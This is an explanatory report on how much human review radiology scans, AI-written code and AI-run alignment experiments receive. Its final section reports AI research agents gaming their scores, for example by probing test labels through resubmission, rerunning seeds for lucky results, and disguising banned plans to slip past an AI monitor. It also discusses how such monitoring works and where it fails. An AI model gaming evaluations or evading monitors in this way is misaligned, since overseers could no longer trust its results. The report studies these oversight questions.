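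The researchers controlled the reading speed and balanced the difficulty of the cases, so harder cases are unlikely to explain the result. But the situation was artificial. A radiologist told to work twice as fast may have no chance to develop better shortcuts, and the time per scan in British hospitals is falling by a few percent a year, not by half. Results from only two speeds aren't enough to estimate how many extra misses a 5% cut would cause, because misses may not rise in proportion to the time cut.

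More work can also cause errors by tiring people out, even if they don't read any faster. In other experiments, radiologists detected bone fractures and lung nodules less accurately after a day of reading than before it. A hospital that lengthens shifts to handle more scans could therefore get worse reports even if its radiologists spend as long on each scan.

### Errors on busy days

Observational studies use real patients and far more scans, but nobody assigns the workload at random. A Dutch team led by Ömer Kasalak examined 49 CT reports that radiologists later corrected. Allegretto reports in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* that the radiologists' workload on the days of those errors averaged 121% of their own normal level. Fifteen of the 49 errors happened on days with a below-normal workload.

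Kasalak's 21% is weaker evidence than it looks, because more errors would fall on busy days even if being busy did no harm. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans on half of all days and 60 on the other half, and every scan carries the same risk of error. The average day has 40 scans, but three quarters of the scans, and therefore three quarters of the errors, fall on the 60-scan days. The average workload on the day of an error is then 50 scans, 25% above normal. In general, this excess equals the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of daily workload to its mean. A standard deviation of 46% of the mean would produce the whole 21%, and 30% would produce 9%.

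*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* has the same problem. It covered 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely. Radiologists read an average of 13 examinations an hour on shifts with a major error and 11 on shifts without one, but a shift with more examinations has more opportunities to contain an error.

In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) studied 643 errors in reading brain and spine scans at an American academic hospital. The hospital recorded more errors per scan on busier shifts. The rate was 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 on shifts with more. When the researchers grouped the shifts differently, the rate reached 3.03 for 67 to 90 scans, about 2.3 times the lowest figure. It was lower above 90 scans, but there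 were few such shifts.

This is the best observational evidence that volume matters, but it has weaknesses. The researchers used the data to set the boundaries between groups, which tends to exaggerate the differences, as does reporting only the best of many statistical tests. They also didn't account for the length of the shift, so a high count could reflect a longer shift rather than faster reading. The hospital found errors through corrected reports and a second look at three randomly chosen scans per shift. It recorded errors in about 0.24% of scans, whereas published estimates of major errors range from 2% to 6%, so it probably missed most of them. The comparison is sound only if the hospital was about as likely to discover an error from a busy shift as from a quiet one.

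Errors did not rise with workload at every hospital. At one medical centre, the number of scans that trainees read on a weekday night rose from 3.0 to 5.2 between 2006 and 2010, while their rate of major discrepancies went from 2.7% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Five scans a night leaves plenty of time for each, so this is weak evidence about overload. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a much busier Chinese emergency service, where junior radiologists on night shifts averaged about 20 reports an hour. Their performance remained comparable despite the load.

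### Difficult scans

Case difficulty can distort these comparisons in either direction. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that a high-volume shift may contain more simple scans, such as normal head CTs. Radiologists should make fewer errors on those, so the study could understate how much high volume increases errors.

For reading time, the bias runs in the opposite direction. In an earlier study, Ivanovic's team compared scans that contained an error with scans of the same type that the same radiologist had read correctly. Errors were associated with both higher shift volume (odds ratio 1.27) and longer reading time (odds ratio 1.18), as Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) reports. Because of the bias, the reading-time result doesn't show that radiologists would make fewer errors if they spent less time on each scan.

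A more likely explanation is that difficult scans both take longer and produce more errors. In this made-up example, extra time helps with both easy and difficult scans:

| Type of scan | Reading time | Scans | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 5 minutes | 100 | 2 |
| Easy | 10 minutes | 100 | 1 |
| Difficult | 20 minutes | 100 | 10 |
| Difficult | 30 minutes | 100 | 6 |

The 19 scans with errors took an average of 21 minutes to read, and the 381 without errors took 16. Harder scans can take longer and also lead to more errors, so these averages don't show that slow reading causes mistakes. Ivanovic's team matched scans by type, but this removes only some of the bias, since one head MRI can be much harder than another. The team also measured reading time as the minutes since the previous report, which includes any phone call in between. An interruption could both lengthen the recorded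 time and cause the error.

A London study matched cases more closely. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's hospital, took 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays on which a colleague had missed something. He paired each with a correct report by the same person on the same body part, for a similar reason and at a similar time of day. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) says the CT scans with a miss took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 for the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

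Lazic's result suggests that unusually fast reading didn't cause most of these misses. But reading times varied so much that the study could not have detected a moderate effect. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the CT difference of roughly −8 to +10 minutes, so radiologists could have spent a third less time on the cases they missed. A subtle abnormality may also make a scan harder to read without changing its type or the reason for ordering it. And Lazic compared readings done at a pace the radiologists had mostly chosen, so the study doesn't show what would happen if their employer made them read faster.

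### The case against workload limits

In 2022 seven radiologists and vision researchers argued that none of this evidence could justify a legal or professional limit on how much a radiologist reads. They were responding partly to lawsuits over "reckless reading". In one case, a radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of a patient's head and neck and missed bleeding around the brain. The patient's lawyer calculated that this was half a second per image and called it careless.

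The group replied that such speeds are normal. A typical American radiologist in private practice does work equivalent to reading about 34 abdominal CT scans a day. Mayo's CT scans averaged 679 images each in 2010. At that size, the radiologist has about 1.1 seconds per image in a seven-hour day, or 0.86 seconds if calls and breaks take up 90 minutes of it. If half a second per image were negligent, much of the profession would be close to negligent. This is a good reason not to single out one radiologist, but it doesn't show that the usual speed is safe.

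Their objection to counting images per minute is more convincing. A limit on that rate would make radiologists spend five times as long on a scan cut into slices one fifth as thick, and there is no evidence that the extra time would improve accuracy. Radiologists also take in much of a scan with peripheral vision while scrolling, then look directly at suspicious areas, rather than examining images one at a time.

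Expert radiologists find abnormalities sooner than trainees and make fewer errors, because practice teaches them what a normal scan looks like. In one experiment, radiologists could tell normal from abnormal prostate scans at better than chance after seeing each image for only 48 milliseconds, though the researchers acknowledge that patients need far greater accuracy. In some experiments with chest X-rays, radiologists did about as well in four seconds as with unlimited time. They nearly always spotted obvious cancers within a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

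More time might even do harm. In one study, what trainees noticed late in a search was more often a false alarm than a real abnormality. Forcing people to slow down had no apparent effect on their errors in a laboratory search task that didn't involve medical images. Radiologists also differ a lot, so a single limit would hold back some fast, accurate readers and still be too high for others. In one study of night work, 10 of 32 radiologists made fewer errors at night than during the day, although most made more.

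The group cites the 80-hour weekly limit on American trainee doctors' work as a warning. A member of the commission behind the rule later recalled devising it by "informal reasoning" on his porch. Trainees slept better under such limits, but a meta-analysis found no uniform benefit for patient safety. A cap on scans per shift would also leave more scans unread unless hospitals found more radiologists.

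These arguments are strongest against a precise national limit. They don't show that workload is harmless, and the group considers it almost certain that accuracy falls once the workload is high enough. It proposes measuring how each radiologist's accuracy changes with reading speed, which would be far more informative than another comparison of busy and quiet days. Professional bodies elsewhere have set limits without such studies. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, British guidance from 2012 allows up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, and Japanese guidance from 2022 allows four.

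Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a much stricter limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift, or about two to three an hour over nine hours. Mayo's 2010 load of about 12 scans per eight-hour day was well under that limit, even though radiologists there had to read 16 images a minute. If volume causes the errors, reducing every shift to the volume of the lightest group would cut recorded errors by 43%, from 2.36 to 1.34 per 1,000 scans (the paper gives 57%, which is the share that would remain).

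The radiologists averaged roughly 35 scans a shift, so 1,000 scans took about 29 shifts. At 19 scans a shift, they would take 53, or 24 extra shifts for each recorded error prevented. The true number of extra shifts per error prevented is probably much lower, because most errors go unrecorded. If the real error rate were 2% and fell by the same proportion, those 24 shifts would prevent nearly nine errors. A hospital that capped shifts at 19 scans without adding any shifts would leave about 46% of its scans unread.

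## How much human review does AI-written code receive?

The share of work that people review can fall further in software than in radiology. A hospital can't ignore a patient's scan, but a software company can merge a code change that nobody has read, and engineers can often undo a bad one within minutes. At one company with unusually detailed records, about a third of code changes received no human review by the spring of 2026, and nearly half received only a silent approval, where a person approved the change without writing a comment. There is less evidence that people neglect AI-written changes in particular, since human review at that company declined regardless of who or what had written the code.

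### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each merged, with the help of AI. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

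The researchers first estimated how much AI raised output. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They used this method, called difference-in-differences, because early adopters were already much more productive, so comparing them directly with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew 30% and the colleagues' grew 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1).

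This method works only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their trends did not differ significantly before adoption, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain reached about 46% as use accumulated. Actual output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much of the remaining growth happened across all developers at once in early 2026, so the design can't show how much of it AI caused.

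The review figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect. The whole company got AI reviewers at about the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group and could only describe how review changed. Human coverage fell from 89% to 68%, and the share of pull requests with a substantive review, one that includes a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%.

Multiplying these shares by the 3.1-fold growth in volume shows where the extra pull requests went:

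| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment written by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed far more changes than before, but only 26 of the 210 extra pull requests got a written comment from a person. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

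A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But the median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the changes approved without comment grew in size by the same proportion, a reviewer would have had to read more than three times as much code to read each one in full.

Hiring did little to relieve reviewers, because new engineers also write code. Total volume grew 3.1-fold and output per developer grew 2.1-fold, so the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5-fold. The number of reviewers grew by the same factor, so the load on each reviewer doubled because each developer's output doubled.

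Software took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and it passed the share with a human review within months of the announcement. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

Waiting times suggest that human reviewers never caught up. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in early 2026. But for pull requests with a substantive human review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume rose sharply. The overall wait got shorter because a smaller share of pull requests received a substantive human review.

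### Did AI-written changes get less attention?

He's team compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, the AI-written ones were 0.2 percentage points less likely to get a human review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They went through about the same number of review rounds, but received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

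Review most likely became less thorough because the total volume of code grew beyond what reviewers could handle, which affected every change in the queue. AI contributed by raising that volume, including the volume of code that developers did not label as AI-written. Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code.

The number of pull requests may not be the whole explanation. Managers might have wanted fewer human reviews once AI reviewers were available, even if that number had stayed the same. The comparison also depends on the company's labels. Some unlabelled changes probably contain AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

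### What the revert rate misses

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, but pull requests per developer rose by 80%. If thinner review had let through many more serious bugs, engineers should have had to undo a larger share of changes. The fall is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though reverts are only one sign of trouble.

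Engineers often repair a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features (2.1-fold) and pull requests overall (1.8-fold), but He's team couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But this test misses later fixes and fixes by colleagues.

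Easy changes can also lower the overall revert rate even as important changes become less reliable. Suppose a team reverts 10 of 1,000 important changes, or 1%. It then adds 2,000 trivial changes that never need reverting, while reverts among the other 1,000 double to 20. The overall revert rate falls to 0.67%.

Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can revert the code that caused it. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain may never be reverted. Fewer people can spot these problems if fewer read the code.

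The stable rate has at least two innocent explanations. AI reviewers may have caught the bugs that people would have caught, or the lost human reviews might not have caught many anyway. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for a company thinking of cutting human review without adding AI review.

### Open-source projects

Studies of public code cover many more projects, but their results seem to conflict on whether people review agent-written changes less. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare different projects and count different things as reviews.

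*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Most of the rest were reviewed only by AI. The study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

That sample includes many repositories for which the researchers had no human-written pull requests to compare. When they looked only at repositories with both kinds, the difference in human coverage disappeared:

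| Same repositories | Agent-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any review, by a person or AI | 71% | 65% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human reviewers only | 6% | 17% |
| Human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The last three rows are calculated from the study's counts for all pull requests, including those without a review. People were about as likely to take part in agent-written pull requests as in others, but wrote about 40% fewer review comments on them. The comment figures exclude instructions to AI agents and other software. Instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests and under 2% on the others.

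Reviews of agent-written code therefore seem to have been less deep, although coverage was no lower. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study counts remarks such as "thanks" as review comments, and someone who tells an agent to fix a particular fault may have read the code closely.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 50.2% of agent-written pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. A gap remained after adjusting for size, with 27.8% of agent-written pull requests receiving more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, compared with 34.5% of human-written ones. But the share merged without any human review was similar, at 34.5% for agent-written pull requests and 30.5% for human-written ones.

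The figures for merges differ from those for comments partly because reviewers can approve a change without commenting. The merge figures also average the rates of individual projects, so a tiny project counts as much as a huge one. Suppose one project merges 1,000 agent-written changes, 800 of them without human review, and nine others merge 10 each, 2 of them without human review. Across all the changes, 75% had no human review, but the average project's rate is 26%. The average across projects better describes a typical maintainer's habits, while the pooled figure better describes the code that people end up running.

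It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. Often the only person in the discussion is the one who asked the agent for the change. If the agent is considered the author, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds independent review more common for agent-written changes than it was for human-written ones. If the agent is considered a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply.

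Neither definition fits every case. Someone who wrote a detailed plan for the agent may share the mistaken assumptions behind the code. A person who typed only one sentence sees the code almost as an outsider would, so they can review it more independently, but only if they read it.

Some evidence suggests that AI-generated code makes more work for human reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The analysis covers only reviews that took place, so many agent-written changes may still get no review. The extra rounds may also mean that the code needed more correction, not that reviewers examined it more closely.

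Comments that mention code outside the change may also indicate a deeper review, since a change can look fine on its own and still duplicate or break something elsewhere. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing item outside the change, with no robust difference from human-written pull requests. Reviewers who comment on agents' code thus seem to look about as far beyond it as they do with human-written code, but these data don't cover changes that received no comments.

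Public records also omit some screening that happens before a review. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani describes using AI tools to sort batches of incoming pull requests. A maintainer who ignores a pull request after this sorting may leave no record of having considered it.

Many projects now have explicit rules on AI contributions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these rules generally allow AI help as long as contributors disclose it and a person stays involved and accountable. Projects with such rules tend to have more extensive review discussions. The rules may have caused this, or projects that already cared about review may have been more likely to adopt them.

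### Anthropic's code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has been unusually open about how it reviews AI-written code. It sells the coding and review tools it describes, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told the company that many of their pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that output per engineer is eight times the 2021–2025 average and that Claude writes about 80% of merged code. The share is about 90% on the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

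*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that merges in the company's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure seems to be a peak, not an average. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Anthropic also switched from ordinary pull requests to a new review system during the summer, so part of the increase might come from engineers and agents splitting work into smaller changes.

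Even 17,000 changes a day would be far too many to read closely. At five minutes each, they would take about 1,400 hours, or a full working day for roughly 180 people.

Anthropic decides which code people should review based on risk. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, says that it reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code and that some entire codebases require human approval. Automated reviewers can approve changes to other code. The system logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for people to approve, and security staff test it by trying to slip malicious changes past it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says the company still wants specialists to review security-sensitive code and lawyers to judge legal risk.

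On the Claude Code team, software classifies each change by risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people. An AI agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated testing among the parts of the code that always need a person's approval.

Clinton also reports that the share of pull requests with "substantive review comments" rose from 16% to 54%. This share seems to include comments by AI reviewers, since Clinton attributes the rise to confidence in the agents' findings. It therefore can't be compared with the fall from 39% to 21% at He's company, a figure that counts only comments written by people. A measure that includes AI comments can more than triple even if people write no more comments than before.

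### Is human reading the right measure?

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) argue that whether a person read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for safety. They would rather ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, is best able to catch it. Reading every line of a fix to a help message does little good, and a person who reads a complicated change may still miss a fault that a test would expose.

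They also count time spent repairing bad code as part of the time review takes, because repairs can take longer than the reading time saved. They want most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. Between June and September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

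He's study supports part of this argument. Half of that company's pull requests had only a silent approval even before volume rose sharply. A statistic that counts a silent approval the same as a careful review is a poor guide to safety, and a company could raise it to 100% by having people click a button to approve each pull request.

The revert rate is also an imprecise proxy. A team that keeps cutting human review until reverts rise will tend to remove the reviews that prevented other kinds of damage, such as a gradual decline in code quality or security holes that nobody has found. Incident counts help, but they too include only problems that someone has noticed.

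The fall in Anthropic's revert rate is also hard to interpret. If merges doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20%. Better models, more testing or a different mix of changes could have lowered the share, so the fall doesn't show that the team could safely remove human reviewers under other conditions.

Another objection is that the team's AI reviewers may not be independent. Paddo, a developer who writes about AI coding, points out that they are all Claude, which also wrote most of the code. Clinton says that agents with separate, narrow tasks don't share biases and blind spots, but Paddo's results suggest that they sometimes do. One Claude model failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time.

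In paddo's projects, models from other companies found serious bugs in 29 of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and Claude decided which findings were valid. The figures are still evidence against treating several Claude reviews as independent checks. If the only person involved is also the author of the change, human review isn't an independent check either.

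Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers, which Osmani, Lunt and Wang recognise as a purpose of review. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), their post says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was already true of most large programs when people wrote all the code, but someone usually understood each part. If nobody understands a part, engineers will find it harder to judge a risky change to it or repair a failure that the AI tools can't explain.

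These objections matter less when a team can easily undo its mistakes. Anthropic employees use new versions of Claude Code before the public does, the company releases them gradually, and engineers can quickly switch off a faulty feature. These safeguards can't undo the theft of a customer's data. They also offer little protection when a bug in research code produces a believable but wrong number, because the program keeps running and nobody has a reason to revert the change.

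## How much human review do AI-run research experiments receive?

Hardly anyone publishes records of who reviewed the experiments that AI agents run, although software companies keep similar records of who approved each code change. The two best-documented cases are studies that Anthropic released in April and August 2026. In both, software scored almost every experiment, while people built the scoring system and examined a small number of finished methods. Neither study reports how many hours people spent on review. Figures from other laboratories and academic conferences are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that the most dramatic forecast of how much research will go unchecked is far too high.

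### Nine agents and one score

Both studies automated research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, examines how a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI model. People will face this problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the study, a small model labelled examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat replies, and made many mistakes. The agents had to train a larger model on those labels so that it became more accurate than the small one.

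The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

score = (S − W) / (G − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, G is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and S is the larger model's accuracy with the method under test. If W is 60%, G is 80% and S is 75%, the method scores 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The comparison favors the agents, who were free to invent new methods and had far more working hours, though each agent-hour cost only about $22.

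The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. For the five test examples they were least sure about, agents learned the correct labels by flipping one prediction at a time, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds and kept the version that scored best by chance. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

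Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Neither account explains how the researchers found these entries or how long it took, so it is hard to say how many they might have missed.

The agents could check their score as often as they liked, so new data provided a better test. The researchers took two methods the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to maths and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. The method had scored 0.78 on chat data but gained half a percentage point on Sonnet 4, which could easily be noise, although the researchers suspect their own implementation was partly to blame for the small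 gain.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) seems wrong to describe proposing research directions as people's only meaningful role in this study. The agents still scored almost three times the human baseline without assigned directions. People also designed the tests, threw out the gamed entries and ran the transfer experiments, and without that work a reader might have taken 0.97 at face value.

### Ten alignment failures

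In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten common failings of AI models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. To test each method, an agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, then sent it to a separate program for scoring.

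That program ran three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each. It combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on even a single benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score 43%, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2.

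As a human baseline, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failings, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic highlights that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while people closed 20%, which compares the agents' winning methods with the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

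The methods transferred better than those in April. The top method for each failing beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

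This success depended on having several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap on another by 12%.

AI monitors did most of the checking for cheating. Before each training run, one monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and another checked that the code matched the agent's written description of its method. After the runs, AI models read the agents' transcripts and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None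 of these became a winning method.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning. This conclusion is based on the agents' behavior, not a measured detection rate, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not hold for future models.

### Where people spent their time

At $4 per agent-hour in API charges, 50 agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $9,600, or about $6 for each of the 1,601 methods. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so $6 would buy 2.4 minutes of a researcher's time. Spending half an hour reading each method would have taken 800 hours and cost $120,000, more than twelve times as much as the agents. These figures leave out the cost of the graphics processors, but including it is unlikely to change the comparison much.

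People instead checked the benchmarks, inspecting roughly 25 test questions and 25 model responses for each candidate before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks per failing, including the hidden one, that comes to between 2,000 and 3,000 items.

The human proposals got more human review than the agents' methods. A second expert examined each of the 30 ideas before the researchers accepted it, whereas a monitor approved the agents' code. The agents had to write a short paper on each method before training so that a person could later understand and check it, but the study doesn't report how many of these papers anyone read.

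The automatic scorer could not catch one problem in the results. It rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, including instruction following. It tested instruction following with only 200 prompts, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the scorer would reject the method. All ten winning methods passed, but the instruction-following score fell in every case, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't, even though some of the runs shared a starting model. A person looking at all the results together can see this pattern, which the scorer missed because it judged each method separately.

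In the April study, Wen and colleagues reported that they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This is encouraging because it means a person can fairly quickly assess a method that took 800 agent-hours to produce. But the finding covers only the finished methods, not the experiments behind them. The researchers also expect agents rewarded only for their scores to eventually produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

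### What AI laboratories disclose

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported. The share of changes that people review could be lower than 88%, because someone who tells an agent what to change has presumably steered it even if nobody reads the code afterwards. It could also be higher, because people might review changes that agents made without any steering.

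It also counts code changes rather than experiments. One change might start 500 training runs, while another corrects a spelling mistake.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu used the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. This suggests AI is doing more of the research, but it doesn't show who checks the work.

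METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR identifies as most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

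A laboratory can make faster progress with almost any amount of human review. Suppose it doubles its experiments from 100 to 200 a week and its models improve twice as fast. Its staff might still spend an hour reviewing each experiment, or they might have cut that to half an hour or stopped checking altogether. Skipping checks could speed up measured progress for a while. To show how much review its experiments get, a laboratory would have to publish the number of experiments, the number of results that people relied on, and the hours that independent reviewers spent on them.

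### Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Better records exist for academic conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work and referees review nearly every paper. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021, 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. Submissions to ICLR grew from about 7,300 in 2024 to about 19,500 in 2026.

So far the number of reviewers has kept up with submissions. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers in 2014 and about 20,500 in 2025, and the number per submission rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.95. ICLR collected about 75,800 reviews in 2026, or 3.9 per paper. Conferences can add reviewers this quickly because they recruit many of them from among the authors who submit papers. If AI lets the same authors write three times as many papers, the number of potential reviewers won't grow.

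Counting reviewers also ignores how experienced they are and how long they spend on each paper. NeurIPS has twice tested its decisions by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%. The process was therefore quite unreliable, but there is no sign that it got worse as submissions grew more than fivefold between the two tests.

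Both tests took place before reviewers could have a chatbot write their reviews. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI had written or substantially altered about a tenth of the text in ICLR's reviews for that year. Across the conferences they studied, such text was more common in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers used AI because they were short of time. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. If that is right, the average paper received about 3.1 reviews with some human writing, rather than 3.9. Any false positives would make the real share smaller, but some of the remaining reviewers may have let AI do much of the thinking and rewritten the result themselves.

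Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that rules often ban reviewers from using AI but that many secretly use it anyway. It also reports that good writing no longer helps reviewers recognise good research, since AI can polish a weak paper. Reviewers may therefore need more time per paper to judge as well as they did before.

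Even a careful reviewer sees only what the authors choose to report. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites an evaluation of two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The systems' faults included choosing favourable benchmarks and reporting the best of many results. These are easy to miss in a finished paper, and the evaluators needed the code and logs to find them.

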